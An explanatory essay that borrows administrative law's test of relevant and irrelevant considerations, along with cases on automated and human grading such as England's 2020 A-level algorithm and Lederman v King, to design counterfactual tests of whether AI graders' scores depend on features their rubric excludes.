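# Testing Whether AI Graders Rely on Legally Irrelevant Features of What They Score

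## What is an irrelevant consideration in law, and what is one for an AI grader?

An AI grader is a large language model (LLM) that scores a text. Researchers usually call it an "LLM judge". Teachers and testing companies use AI graders on essays and exam answers. AI developers use them to score the output of other models, and use the scores to rank models and train new ones. Most AI graders work from a rubric, which is a written list of requirements, called criteria. Some rubrics also include a reference answer, an official or expert answer for comparison.

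A grader can give a plausible score for a bad reason, such as an essay's length, its tidy headings, or the name at the top. Administrative law, which governs how public authorities use their powers, has long dealt with a similar problem. When somebody challenges an official's decision, judges ask whether the official considered the matters that the governing statute made relevant and ignored those it excluded. To apply this test to an AI grader, a tester must first decide which features of an answer should affect the score. The test is used here only for measurement, because a language model has no legal duties.

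An official takes a matter into account by thinking about it, but for an AI grader, "taking into account" can mean only that the score depends on the matter. In other words, the score changes when that one feature of the answer changes and everything else stays the same.

### Three grading formats

In the simplest format, the grader receives the rubric and the answer and returns a single score, such as 7 out of 10. A reader can't tell from the score how much each criterion contributed.

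In criterion-by-criterion grading, the grader marks each criterion separately, often just as met or not met, and a formula combines the marks into a total. If c₁ is 1 when the answer meets the first criterion and 0 when it does not, and the rubric's author made that criterion worth w₁ points, the total is w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ and so on. The grader judges whether the answer meets each criterion but does not decide how much each one is worth.

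In pairwise comparison, the grader receives two answers to the same question and picks the better one. AI developers rely heavily on this format because the most common way of training models on human preferences starts with many such choices. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual mathematical model, called Bradley-Terry-Luce. It assigns each answer a hidden quality r, and the probability that answer A beats answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This probability is 50% if the answers have equal quality, about 73% if A's quality is higher by 1, and about 88% if it is higher by 2.

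The formula uses only the difference between the two qualities, so anything that adds the same amount to both answers cancels out. A grader that favours headings will show no sign of it when comparing two answers that both have them, but it would mark both too high if it scored each one separately.

### The legal test

The standard English statement on irrelevant considerations comes from a case about deer hunting. In August 1993 Somerset County Council voted by 26 to 22 to ban hunting with hounds on a common it owned, mainly because the majority thought hunting cruel. The local hunt sued and won, and the council lost its appeal in 1995. According to Casemine's summary of the judgment, *R v. Somerset CC Ex p. Fewings (Quantock Staghounds)*, the council held its powers over the land for the "benefit, improvement or development" of its area. Two of the three appeal judges found that the councillors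 had never applied that test and had acted as if the council were a private landowner, free to ban whatever it disliked.

The third judge, Lord Justice Simon Brown, dissented. It is nevertheless his opinion that later courts quote, because in it he sorted considerations into three categories:

- **Required:** matters that the statute, expressly or by implication, identifies as ones the decision-maker must have regard to.
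- **Forbidden:** matters that the statute clearly identifies as ones the decision-maker must not have regard to.
- **Optional:** matters that the decision-maker may weigh if, in his own judgment, he thinks it right to do so.

An official can therefore fail the test in two ways, by ignoring a required consideration or by using a forbidden one. Using or ignoring an optional consideration is normally not an error.

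The judges in the hunting case agreed on the categories but disagreed about which one cruelty belonged in. Simon Brown thought the welfare of animals and the moral views of the community could bear on the benefit of the area, while the majority thought moral repugnance alone was no ground under that statute. Applying the categories therefore requires someone to interpret the statute, and competent readers can disagree.

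In a challenge to the third runway at Heathrow, the UK Supreme Court considered how to treat matters that the statute does not mention. The transport secretary had adopted a national policy in favour of the runway, and environmental groups argued that he had unlawfully failed to take the Paris Agreement on climate change into account. Hodge and Sales (2020) gave the court's unanimous judgment in *R (Friends of the Earth Ltd) v Heathrow Airport Ltd*. They adopted the three categories and an older New Zealand ruling by Justice Cooke that a matter does not become required merely because many people, including the court, would have considered it. An unlisted matter becomes required only if it is "so obviously material" that leaving it out would be irrational. Irrationality here means *Wednesbury* unreasonableness, a strict standard named after a 1948 case, which requires that no reasonable decision-maker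 could have reached the decision.

Officials need not work through every factor that someone might think relevant and decide to discount it. An official who does consider an optional matter may rationally give it no weight. In the Heathrow case, the minister's expert advisers had told him that domestic carbon targets already covered the country's obligations under the treaty, and he chose not to take the treaty further into account. Hodge and Sales found that choice plainly rational. They left open whether it would have been an error not to consider the treaty at all.

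They added a point that also applies to pairwise comparison. The three shortlisted airport schemes had broadly similar carbon emissions, so the treaty gave no basis for preferring one to another. It could matter only in deciding whether to build anything.

Australian law is nearly the same. Its leading case, *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend Ltd* (1986), concerned the first limb. A commissioner had recommended granting land in the Northern Territory to its traditional Aboriginal owners and had commented, as the statute required, on the harm the grant might do to others. He underestimated the harm to a mining company because its vague evidence had led him to place its uranium deposit in the wrong part of the area. The company then sent the correct location to the government. The minister had changed twice by the time the grant was approved, and the new minister relied on a departmental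 summary that left this information out. The High Court held unanimously that he had to consider the harm to others, and therefore the most current information about it.

Justice Mason's judgment in *Peko-Wallsend* sets out the working rules. Someone who challenges a decision because a matter was ignored must show that the decision-maker was required to consider it, not just allowed to. Courts decide what was required by reading the statute, and they look to its subject matter, scope and purpose where the text doesn't settle the question. Some omissions are too trivial to count. The decision-maker generally decides how much weight to give each consideration. These rules also apply to ministers, though the statute may leave a minister free to consider wider policy.

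The rule against considering forbidden matters mirrors the rule that required ones must be considered. Preston (2006), then Chief Judge of the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales, describes both in *Judicial review of illegality and irrationality of administrative decisions in Australia*. He quotes another judge's image of an official who picks up a red herring, looks it over and puts it down again, which is not an error provided the herring did not affect the decision. Conversely, an official who mentions a required matter and then disregards it has failed to consider it, whatever the written reasons look like. In both situations the test is whether the matter influenced the decision, and a mention alone does little to show that.

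In the United States, the usual starting point is the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. The road safety agency had scrapped a rule that required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts. It had come to doubt the seatbelts, but its explanation did not discuss requiring airbags alone. The Court held that an agency normally acts arbitrarily if it relied on factors "which Congress has not intended it to consider", or entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem. These two faults correspond to the two limbs described earlier. An agency also normally acts arbitrarily if its explanation runs counter to the evidence or is too implausible to pass as a difference of view.

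The American wording on forbidden considerations is looser than the English. Simon Brown treats a consideration as forbidden only if it is clearly excluded, whereas a factor that Congress "has not intended" an agency to consider might, taken literally, be any factor Congress never mentioned. A tester who borrowed the American phrase would call far more features of an essay forbidden, on less evidence. The English and Australian version is better to borrow because it requires the tester to point to something in the text or its purpose.

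### Why courts leave weight alone

Courts mostly refuse to say how much a relevant consideration should count, and the main reason is constitutional. The legislature gave that choice to the official, so a judge who reweighs the factors takes over the official's power. Preston treats this line between legality and merits as the foundation of the subject, while conceding that it is porous. There is also a practical reason, since reasonable people weigh things differently and a decision is not mistaken just because a judge would have struck a different balance.

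He also warns that losing parties tend to present a complaint about weight as a complaint about relevance. Critics of AI graders can do the same. A critic who says "the grader ignored the evidence criterion" sometimes means only that the grader gave the evidence fewer marks than the critic would have.

Buyl and colleagues give an example of how much the weight given to each principle can matter. A user who feels tired and cannot concentrate asks a chatbot for advice. Three principles apply to the reply: be accurate, refer the user to experts, and reduce the user's anxiety. Annotators (people or models that label answers) who rank these principles differently prefer different replies, even though they all consider the same three principles and nothing else.

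The latitude over weight has limits. In *Peko-Wallsend*, Mason accepted that a court may intervene where an official gave great weight to a trivial factor or none to an important one, though he preferred to treat such cases as unreasonableness. A text can also set the weights itself. The planning statute in the Heathrow case, for example, allows a national policy to set out the relative weight of its criteria. A rubric that assigns points to each criterion likewise fixes their weights, so a grader that weighs them differently plainly departs from the text.

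### When an error matters

A proven error undoes a decision only if it is material, meaning that it could have changed the outcome. The rules in the three countries have the same structure but different thresholds.

In England and Wales, section 31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act 1981 requires the High Court to refuse a remedy if it appears highly likely that the outcome for the claimant would not have been substantially different without the unlawful conduct. The court can disregard this rule for reasons of exceptional public interest. Heathrow's owner made this kind of argument in the Court of Appeal, saying that the minister would very probably have adopted the same policy anyway. The Court of Appeal rejected it. The Supreme Court then found no breach, so the argument was no longer needed.

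Australian law requires less certainty that the error made a difference. In the High Court of Australia's *LPDT v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2024), a Vietnamese man with several criminal convictions had lost his visa, and a tribunal had refused to restore it. The tribunal misapplied three of the considerations the minister required it to weigh. For instance, it found that the man had reoffended after a formal warning about his visa, though there was no evidence of any warning. The lower court thought the errors made no difference because so much else counted against him, but the High Court unanimously disagreed.

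*What If?*, a commentary on the ruling by the barrister McDonald-Norman, explains that the challenger must show that the decision could realistically have been different, not that it would have been. The judges called this threshold undemanding. They refused to guess how the tribunal would have reweighed the case without its errors, because a court that does so is making the decision itself. It was enough that the errors had contributed to an overall judgment. One judge added that a court should assess several errors together, not separately. McDonald-Norman recalls a judge asking whether a wall of ten bricks really falls down when one or two are removed, and he answers that it depends on how the wall was built.

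American law is less settled. The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs federal agencies, tells courts to take "due account" of "the rule of prejudicial error", so a harmless mistake should not invalidate a decision. This conflicts with the earlier *Chenery* doctrine of 1943, under which a court may uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency itself gave, and so ordinarily sends the matter back to the agency when it finds an error. The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025) describes a dispute over flavoured e-cigarettes that involved both rules. The Food and Drug Administration had refused to authorise the products without reading marketing plans that it had earlier called critical. It argued that the omission was harmless because it had already found similar plans inadequate. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion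 Investments, LLC* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged the tension between the rules and returned the question to the lower court. A post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, calls the decision the Court's first extended discussion of the prejudicial error rule.

An irrelevant factor with an even chance of having changed the result would count as material under both the English and Australian rules. The rules differ on factors that had only a small chance of changing it. For a grader, "the outcome" must also be defined beforehand, because a shift of half a mark may change who comes first in the class without changing who passes.

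### From statute to rubric

In AI grading, the rubric corresponds to the statute and the grader to the official. The answer corresponds to the file the official considers, and the score to the official's decision. The tester reviews the score as a court would review that decision.

Take a history essay on why Britain repealed the Corn Laws, its tariffs on imported grain, in 1846. The rubric has three criteria, and the grader returns one overall mark:

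1. The essay's factual claims are accurate.
2. The essay argues for a clear answer to the question.
3. The essay supports its argument with specific evidence.

Below them stands one instruction: do not deduct marks for spelling. Ten features of an essay sort as follows.

| Feature of the essay | Class | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Required | Criterion 1 |
| A clear answer to the question | Required | Criterion 2 |
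| Specific evidence | Required | Criterion 3 |
| Paragraphs copied from a textbook | Required | Unlisted, but too obviously material to ignore |
| Discussion of opposing views | Optional | Unlisted; may strengthen the argument |
| Headings | Optional | Unlisted; may make the argument easier to follow |
| Length | Optional | Unlisted; see below |
| A confident tone | Optional | Unlisted; see below |
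| Spelling | Forbidden | Express instruction |
| The author's name | Forbidden | Implied by the purpose of the rubric |

Some of these placements are debatable. Copying is the grading equivalent of a "so obviously material" consideration, because the rubric's author did not mention it but no reasonable examiner would give full marks to a transcribed textbook. This class should stay small, because a tester who adds to it freely is rewriting the rubric.

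A feature can be informative and still be legally irrelevant. If a grader has some record of a student's earlier work, her name may well predict the quality of her essay, and using it might bring the grader closer to the right mark on average. Using the name is still forbidden, because the purpose of the exercise is to mark this essay, and a student who has improved since last year should get the benefit.

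Length is harder to classify. A longer essay has more room for evidence, so longer essays will tend to earn more under criterion 3, and they should. Length that comes from repetition is more doubtful. The rubric does not expressly exclude credit for length, but padding is difficult to connect with any of the three criteria, and a critic could argue that the rubric's purpose excludes it by implication. A confident tone is similarly difficult to classify, because it may help an argument or only hide a weak one. A careful tester would put both length and tone in the optional class and then ask the *Wednesbury* question of whether a reasonable examiner could have given the feature so much weight.

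Four of the ten features are optional, and the share would grow with a longer list, because two essays can differ in endless ways and a rubric covers only a handful. A feature that the rubric does not list is not necessarily forbidden, so an experiment showing that headings raise the score does not by itself show that the grader broke its rubric. The experimenter also needs to argue either that the words or purpose of the rubric rule out considering headings, or that no reasonable grader would give them that much weight.

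Small changes of wording move features between classes. If a rubric writer deletes the instruction about spelling, spelling becomes optional. If the writer adds "Award marks only for the three criteria above", almost no features remain optional, since headings, for example, can then count only through their effect on the argument. A rubric writer who wants a narrow grader can get one by adding that sentence, and a tester should look for it before calling anything a bias.

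The scoring format also affects how much room a grader has to consider optional features. A single overall score leaves a lot of room, and a pairwise comparison that asks only "which answer is better?" leaves at least as much. A checklist leaves the least. If a criterion reads "names the prime minister who carried the repeal", the mark should depend only on whether the essay names Robert Peel, not on its tone or headings. If changing the headings changes the mark on that criterion, that is much stronger evidence of a fault than the same change in an overall score.

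### The same idea in educational measurement

Specialists in testing independently arrived at a related distinction. The psychologist Samuel Messick described two threats to the validity of a test. One is construct underrepresentation, where the test misses part of what it is supposed to measure (the "construct"). The other is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores differ because of something outside the construct. For example, a mathematics test written in difficult English partly measures reading. The first threat corresponds closely to ignoring a required consideration in law, and the second to using a forbidden one.

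In measurement terms, an observed score can be written as X = C + B + E, where C is the part that reflects the construct, B is the systematic effect of irrelevant features, and E is random error. If the three parts are uncorrelated, the variance of X is the sum of their variances, and construct-irrelevant variance is the variance of B. In practice, they are seldom uncorrelated. Longer essays are often better, for example, so B can't be separated from C using the marks alone, which is why it helps to change one feature at a time.

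Construct-irrelevant variance is a property of a set of scores, whereas the legal test applies to a single decision. Suppose a grader of history essays adds a point for headings, and every student in the class used them. The extra point contributes no variance because everyone gets it, but each mark is still a point too high for a reason unrelated to history. The measurement framework also has no ready counterpart to the law's optional considerations, which a decision-maker may take into account but need not. In measurement, a feature either belongs to the construct or does not, and the person who defines the construct is supposed to have settled which. The legal framework allows for a text whose author left some things to the person applying it, as many rubrics do.

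### Earlier borrowings from law

Others have applied administrative law to automated decisions, with different aims. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) start from the English courts' view of a decision as a process that begins well before the decision itself and continues into its effects. They propose keeping records at every stage, from commissioning a system to investigating its consequences, so that an outsider can review the whole process. They argue that faults often originate outside the model, in the purpose chosen for it or in a bad assumption about its use. This warning applies to testing graders, because the considerations test takes the rubric as given and a grader can follow a foolish rubric perfectly. Cobbe and colleagues also do not claim that private organisations should meet public-sector legal standards.

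Buyl and colleagues study something closer to grading. They define "alignment discretion" as the latitude annotators have in deciding which of two model outputs is better, and compare it with the discretion of judges, who also have to apply broad principles that conflict. They measured annotators' discretion in two public preference datasets and found that annotators had a great deal of it and frequently used it arbitrarily, meaning they went against the principles that applied. Models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ranked the principles in ways that differed significantly from the human preferences. The study is mainly about how annotators balance legitimate considerations, while the considerations test addresses the prior question of whether the things that moved the verdict were legitimate at all.

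### Where the analogy fails

A rubric is easier to change and clarify than a law. A teacher can rewrite it overnight, and the person testing the grader often wrote it. Judges have to infer a legislature's purpose from its words, but a tester can usually ask the rubric's author whether headings were supposed to count. If the author gives a clear answer, there is no need to argue about implied exclusions. The legal method is useful when the author is unavailable or nobody had thought about the point.

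Courts defer to officials on questions of weight because a legislature chose that person or body to decide. Somerset's councillors had also been elected. Nobody has given a language model that kind of discretion, and whoever writes a short rubric may have forgotten to mention length. The optional class of considerations therefore deserves less deference in grading than in law. A school might reasonably insist that its grader disregard every unlisted feature, but it cannot describe the grader's earlier behaviour as disobedience. Scale is another difference. Buyl and colleagues point out that legal precedent develops slowly, case by case, with chances for correction, while a model can repeat the same questionable preference across millions of decisions at once.

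The remaining difference is that a tester can rerun a decision with one fact changed, and a court cannot. The minister who approved the land grant could not decide it again as if he had never seen the defective summary, and he would know from the lawsuit which defect was at issue. This is why the law of materiality is concerned with what "could" have happened, and why the judges in the High Court of Australia refused to speculate. In the Heathrow case the justices relied on statements from the civil servants who had drafted the policy. A tester has no such testimony from an AI grader, only whatever explanation it generates along with the score. But the tester can have it mark the same essay again with a different name at the top, a hundred times if necessary, with no memory of the earlier marks.

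## How has the law dealt with irrelevant factors in grading?

In August 2020, lawyers in England accused the exam regulator of using an irrelevant consideration to grade school-leavers. The regulator had used a statistical formula, far simpler than a language model, and the dispute ended before any judge heard it. The challenge is still a rare attempt to apply the considerations test to automated grades. German courts have long reviewed human examiners' decisions on similar grounds, and a New York court once set aside a computer-generated score given to a teacher.

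### England's A-level algorithm

English students usually take A-levels at 18, and universities make offers that depend on the grades. In March 2020 the government cancelled the exams because of the pandemic. It promised students the grades they would most likely have achieved, and left the regulator, Ofqual, to work out how. *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (Ofqual, 2020) describes the method Ofqual chose.

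Teachers supplied a predicted grade for each student in each subject and ranked their students from best to worst. Ofqual wanted the rankings because people can rank students more reliably than they can judge exactly how good each one is. The predicted grades were generous. If Ofqual had accepted them unchanged, the share of A* grades (the highest) would have risen from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share at B or above from 51.1% to 65%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how their students would do on a good day.

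Ofqual therefore standardised the grades. For each school and subject, its formula predicted a spread of grades from the school's results in recent years. It adjusted the spread if the 2020 group had done better or worse in earlier exams than previous groups. The teachers' ranking then determined who got which grade.

Suppose a school enters 20 students for history, and the formula predicts two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds. The teacher ranks one student third and predicts an A for her, but the student gets a B because only the top two can get As. She would still get a B if the teacher had predicted an A*. If the school's past results had been good enough for three As, she would get an A for the same work. Her grade therefore depends on the school's past results and the teacher's ranking, but not on the teacher's predicted grade.

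The formula was unreliable for small groups, so Ofqual gave more weight to predicted grades where a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, counting past and current entries. Groups of five or fewer kept their predicted grades, according to *Challenge to Ofqual's exam algorithm* (2020), a note from Monckton Chambers, one of the barristers' offices involved. Predictions were generous, so students in small classes tended to gain, which helped fee-paying schools.

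About 40% of candidates received A-level grades below their teachers' predictions, and 3.5% of grades fell by two or more. Ofqual emphasized that 96.4% of final grades matched the prediction or were within one grade of it. These figures are compatible because most reductions were of a single grade, but a student can lose a university place over a single grade. Although many grades were lower than predicted, national results at A and above were 2.4% higher than in 2019.

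### The claim that a school's record was irrelevant

In England, people who plan to challenge a public body in court normally send it a formal warning first, called a letter before action. On 14 August, the day after the results came out, the law firm Leigh Day sent one to Ofqual on behalf of Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an 18-year-old at a London state school. Leigh Day's *Law firm threatening legal action over A-level grades* (2020) summarises the argument, which used both parts of the legal test. The lawyers wrote that the model failed to take account of relevant considerations, such as the teacher's predictions, for a large number of students. They argued that it also took into account irrelevant ones, such as the school's historical success.

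The lawyers separately argued that the class-size rule was irrational. They imagined a student whose teachers predict an A in both maths and further maths. His maths class is large, so the formula lowers his grade to a B, largely because of how earlier students at the school did. He keeps his A in further maths because that class is small.

Three days later the Greater Manchester Combined Authority (GMCA), a regional public body, sent its own letter. GMCA (2020) relied on the statute that sets Ofqual's objectives, which include securing qualifications that give "a reliable indication of knowledge, skills and understanding". GMCA argued that only a grade based on the individual candidate could give such an indication. The statute does not contain the word "individual", but a certificate issued to one person seems meant to indicate that person's knowledge. GMCA overstated its case when it claimed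 that the grades did not reflect a student's diligence in any way, since a diligent student could move up the teacher's ranking.

Ofqual could find support in the same statute, which also gives it the objective that qualifications indicate "a consistent level of attainment (including over time)". The education secretary had also issued a direction asking Ofqual to keep the distribution of grades similar to previous years as far as possible, and Ofqual was legally bound to have regard to it. Employers need that consistency to compare an A from 2020 with an A from 2019.

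Ofqual could have kept national standards steady without looking at each school's record, by lowering all predictions by the same proportion. But that would have lowered the grades of students at schools that had predicted cautiously because other schools had been optimistic. Ofqual said the key purpose of standardisation was fairness between students at different schools, and a school's past results were some evidence of how generous its predictions were. This makes it difficult to call the school's record forbidden under the English test, which requires a clear exclusion.

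The complaint that Ofqual ignored predictions looks stronger. The same ministerial direction called for results based on schools' "judgements of [students'] ability in the relevant subjects". Ofqual could have replied that a ranking is also a judgment of ability. A court might well have concluded that the dispute was over how much weight to give each factor, and asked only whether a rational regulator could have relied so heavily on a school's past results.

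Which factors were relevant to a grade in 2020 depends largely on the grade's purpose, and Ofqual's instructions supported two. If the grade was a forecast of an exam result, anything that improved the forecast was relevant. Ofqual had tested several models on earlier data and chosen the one that predicted most accurately without systematically affecting students with particular protected characteristics, such as race or disability. In 51 of the 55 A-level subjects tested, more than 90% of that model's predictions for 2019 were within one grade of the actual result. If the grade was instead a statement of what the student knew, the results of earlier students at the same school were irrelevant.

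Whoever writes a rubric can create the same conflict. If a teacher tells an AI grader to mark each essay on its merits, but also to keep the class average where it was last year, the teacher has made last year's marks relevant to this year's essays.

No court chose between these readings. On 17 August the government and Ofqual announced that students would receive the higher of the predicted and calculated grades. According to Cornerstone Barristers' *U-turn on A-level algorithm in wake of JR threats* (2020), the lawyers were less than 24 hours from filing the claim. By then Parfitt-Ford's petition had more than 225,000 supporters, so the reversal is poor evidence that the legal argument would have won.

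### German examination law

Germany has a much larger body of law on grading, partly because many of its exams control entry to a profession and the constitution protects the freedom to choose one. Courts there used to defer to examiners almost entirely. Rozek (2023) recounts in *Prüfungsrecht als konkretisiertes Verfassungsrecht* that examiners decided even what a candidate had got right or wrong, and judges intervened only when a mark was wholly untenable. In 1991 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that this gave candidates too little protection.

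Since then, German courts have distinguished between two kinds of examiner judgment. They fully review judgments about the subject itself, such as whether a legal argument is correct, and consult experts if necessary. Examiners have a margin of judgment in deciding how well the candidate handled the particular task, including how persuasive the arguments are, how well the answer is organised and how much each fault should count. Courts check only whether examiners stayed within that margin.

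A 2018 ruling of the Federal Administrative Court, reproduced in Landesanwaltschaft Bayern's *Prüfungsrecht* (2018), lists what that limited check includes. The examiner must have read the whole script and understood it correctly. Improper considerations must not have influenced the assessment. The examiner must apply the same standards to every script for the same task and follow generally accepted marking principles. The judgments must be comprehensible and free of contradictions.

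The candidate in that case had failed the written part of the exam that qualifies German lawyers. His examiners had marked him down for leaving out several legal grounds the imaginary clients might have relied on. He argued that the completeness of a legal analysis is a question of law, which judges should decide for themselves. The court disagreed, holding that the examiner judges what a task requires a candidate to discuss, provided the examiner interprets the task in a way others can follow.

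Rozek traces this deference to equal treatment, whereas English and Australian judges give a constitutional reason. An examiner's standards come from experience with many comparable candidates, and a court that sees one script can't reconstruct them. If the court re-marked the script by its own standards, the candidate who sued would be marked on a different scale from everyone else. This argument applies to AI graders better than the constitutional one because it doesn't depend on who appointed the examiner. A tester who changes one contested score by personal judgment creates the same inequality.

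German law also protects answers that the examiner disagrees with. When a question allows more than one view, the examiner may not mark a defensible answer wrong if the candidate supports it consistently with weighty arguments. The candidate can still lose marks for arguing it badly. This rule does not fit well into the three English categories, but it matters for any AI grader that works from a reference answer. Suppose the reference answer to the Corn Laws question attributes the repeal to the Irish famine, and a student argues soundly that pressure from manufacturers caused it. A grader that marks her down merely for departing from the reference is treating it as the only acceptable answer.

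*SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of methods for grading law exams, applies these rules to AI graders. It adds that an examiner may not penalise the same error twice. If a candidate makes an early error, the examiner should judge the later steps by whether they follow from it. Nagl found no studies that had tested AI graders of legal answers with defensible alternatives or with errors of this kind, although both would be easy to construct.

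Nagl also points to the requirement that German examiners read each script personally and reach their own judgment of it. If the candidate raises substantiated objections, the same examiners must reconsider. On his reading, an AI grader may assist an examiner but not replace one, so a challenge to a purely automatic mark would succeed even if the mark were faultless.

### *Lederman v King*

Sheri Lederman taught fourth grade in Great Neck, New York. The state gave its teachers an annual "growth score" out of 20, calculated by a value-added model. The model predicts each pupil's test results for the year from earlier results and some background facts, then attributes the difference between the actual and predicted results to the teacher. In 2012–13 Lederman scored 14 and the state rated her "Effective". The next year she scored 1 and was rated "Ineffective", although her pupils had done about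 as well as the previous class and met the state's standards at roughly twice the average rate.

One pupil's result illustrates Lederman's complaint. The child scored 394 in third-grade maths, which was in the top percentile, and the model predicted a score of 399 for fourth grade. The child then answered 64 questions correctly and two incorrectly, for a score of 377. Lederman received a growth score of 27 out of 100 for this pupil.

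The state replied that she was confusing achievement with growth. Of her 32 pupils, 26 had done worse than similar pupils elsewhere. The state's expert also picked out the 100 teachers whose pupils had earlier scores most like those of her pupils, and found that the model rated 85 of them effective or better.

Justice Roger McDonough ruled for her in *Matter of Lederman v King* (Supreme Court, Albany County, 2016). Under New York law an official act is arbitrary and capricious if it is "without sound basis in reason or regard to the facts", and the burden of showing this was hers. He gave five reasons:

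- There was convincing evidence that such models are biased against teachers whose pupils score very high or very low.
- Her small class and its large share of high-scoring pupils had a disproportionate effect.
- Pupils already near the top could not show as much growth as others.
- Nobody had explained the fall from 14 to 1.
- The state fixed in advance what percentage of teachers would fall into each rating, however much pupils improved or declined.

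He called the last reason the most telling. No matter what happened in the classrooms, 7% of teachers would be rated "Ineffective". Officially, that rating meant results "well-below State average for similar students". But if most teachers are close to the average, the bottom 7% may not be far below it.

The evidence of bias was more mixed than the judgment implies. The fixed percentages put 84% of all teachers in the top two ratings. If the model penalised teachers of high-scoring classes, a smaller share of the 100 similar teachers should have reached those ratings, but 85 did. McDonough set this comparison aside because the state had given too little detail about it. The unexplained 13-point fall in Lederman's score, while her class stayed much the same, may also reflect noise rather than bias. One of her experts warned that small classes produce larger errors, and her score returned to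 the "Effective" range a year later.

The ruling is narrow. McDonough never used the language of relevant and irrelevant considerations, and he stressed that he was deciding on the record before him, in which the state had left much of the teacher's evidence unanswered. He cancelled only her score for one year. By then the state had suspended the use of these scores in employment decisions and promised a new model, so he dismissed her challenge to the whole system as moot. His ruling also does not bind other judges, because the court, despite its name, is a trial court.

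### Courts and AI marking

Courts have recently ruled on candidates' use of AI in exams, but there is still little law on marking by AI. *Using AI Tools During Exams Undermines Fairness* (Thapliyal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Delhi High Court held that getting answers from an AI tool during an exam justifies a harsher penalty than merely having a phone. Nagl searched German and EU case-law databases up to 12 October 2026. The rulings he derives his requirements from concern human examiners and credit scores, so he presumably found none on an AI grader.

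### How claimants proved what a grade relied on

Ofqual had published the method, so Parfitt-Ford's lawyers could show that his grades depended on his school's record without having to run the formula or see its output for anyone else. German candidates can ask for the main reasons for their marks and check those reasons for an improper one, but an examiner swayed by something improper is unlikely to write it down.

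Neither route works well for a language model. Its developer can publish the rubric and instructions, but no formula exists that would show a critic how much weight headings or length received. The reasons the model generates may also omit whatever affected the score. Lederman's method comes closest to what a tester of AI graders needs, because she compared the very different scores she received for teaching two similar classes. But her comparison could not identify the cause of the difference, because the second class had different children, who took different tests in a different year.

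## How can a test show that a feature moved the score?

A tester of an AI grader can avoid the weakness in Lederman's comparison by changing only one feature of an answer and having the grader mark it again. Researchers call such a change a counterfactual perturbation. Suppose the tester wants to know whether headings raise the mark of the Corn Laws essay. The test has six steps:

1. Choose one feature and define it narrowly. "Headings" could mean a short title above each section, with no change to the text below it.
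2. Decide whether the rubric makes the feature required, forbidden or optional, before seeing any results.
3. Make a second version of each essay that differs from the first only in that feature.
4. Ask people to compare the two versions, without telling them which is the edited one, and confirm that the content is the same.
5. Have the grader mark both versions several times, with the same rubric and settings and no memory of earlier marks.
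6. Compare the changes between versions with the repeat baseline, which is how often the grader changes its verdict on an identical essay.

An effect beyond the baseline is a fault if the feature is forbidden, and the lack of an effect is a fault if the feature is required. For an optional feature, such as headings, whether an effect is a fault depends on its size.

The baseline is necessary because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same essay can get different marks. For *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Schaus and Ronval (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash mark each of 435 handwritten geometry scripts from a Belgian engineering entrance exam four times. Any two runs gave a script exactly the same total in 67.5% of cases, and the average difference was 0.58 marks out of 40. If a tester had reformatted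 these scripts and graded them once more, about a third of the totals would have changed even if formatting had no effect.

Pass-or-fail verdicts were steadier. Over the four runs, 412 scripts always passed or always failed, and 23 (5.3%) got a mixture. The baseline for a test that compares two gradings is lower than 5.3%, because even a script with mixed verdicts gets the same verdict in some pairs of runs. If its verdicts split three to one, they differ in three of the six possible pairs, and if they split evenly, they differ in four. The baseline for a single comparison is therefore between 2.6% and 3.5%.

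### Average effect and flip rate

The average effect of an edit is the mean change in score. For n essays,

average effect = (1/n) × Σ [score(edited) − score(original)].

If the grader marks each version several times, the tester uses the mean of those marks as that version's score. An effect of +1 means the edit raised the mark by one point on average.

It can matter whether an edit adds or removes the feature. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (*RATE*, 2024) distinguish a feature's effect on texts that already have it from its effect on texts that lack it, and warn that the two can differ substantially. Removing headings from well-organised essays may lower their scores more than adding headings to rambling essays raises theirs, so a tester should say which essays were edited and how.

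The flip rate is the share of verdicts that change after the edit:

flip rate = number of changed verdicts / number of verdicts compared.

*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares each grader's verdict on the edited text only with that grader's verdict on the unedited text, because graders have different tendencies to begin with. A flip rate defined this way measures stability, not accuracy, since a flip can also turn a wrong verdict into a right one.

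The average effect and verdict flips can each miss a change that the other detects. If an edit raises half the marks by two points and lowers the other half by two, the average effect is zero, but some verdicts may flip. If it raises a mark from 12 to 15 out of 40, the average effect shows the change, but the student still fails, so the verdict doesn't flip.

### Why the test needs two arms

A grader that gives every essay 7 out of 10 would pass any test of irrelevant features. To catch it, a tester needs a second set of edits, or arm, that changes something the rubric makes relevant and so should move the score. In the Corn Laws essay, naming Disraeli instead of Peel as the prime minister who carried the repeal should lower the mark, and so should deleting the evidence while keeping the argument.

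Even before language models took over grading, automated essay scorers could react too little or too much to changes in an essay. *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) describes systems whose scores hardly moved after large changes in content. Yet adding three words to a 350-word essay could change the predicted score by 50 percentage points.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures a grader with two numbers. S is the share of irrelevant edits after which the verdict stays the same, and R is the share of relevant edits after which it changes. A good grader scores high on both. A grader that never changes its verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, and one that changes it after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. S and R should be kept separate, because averaging them would give both of these useless graders a middling 0.5.

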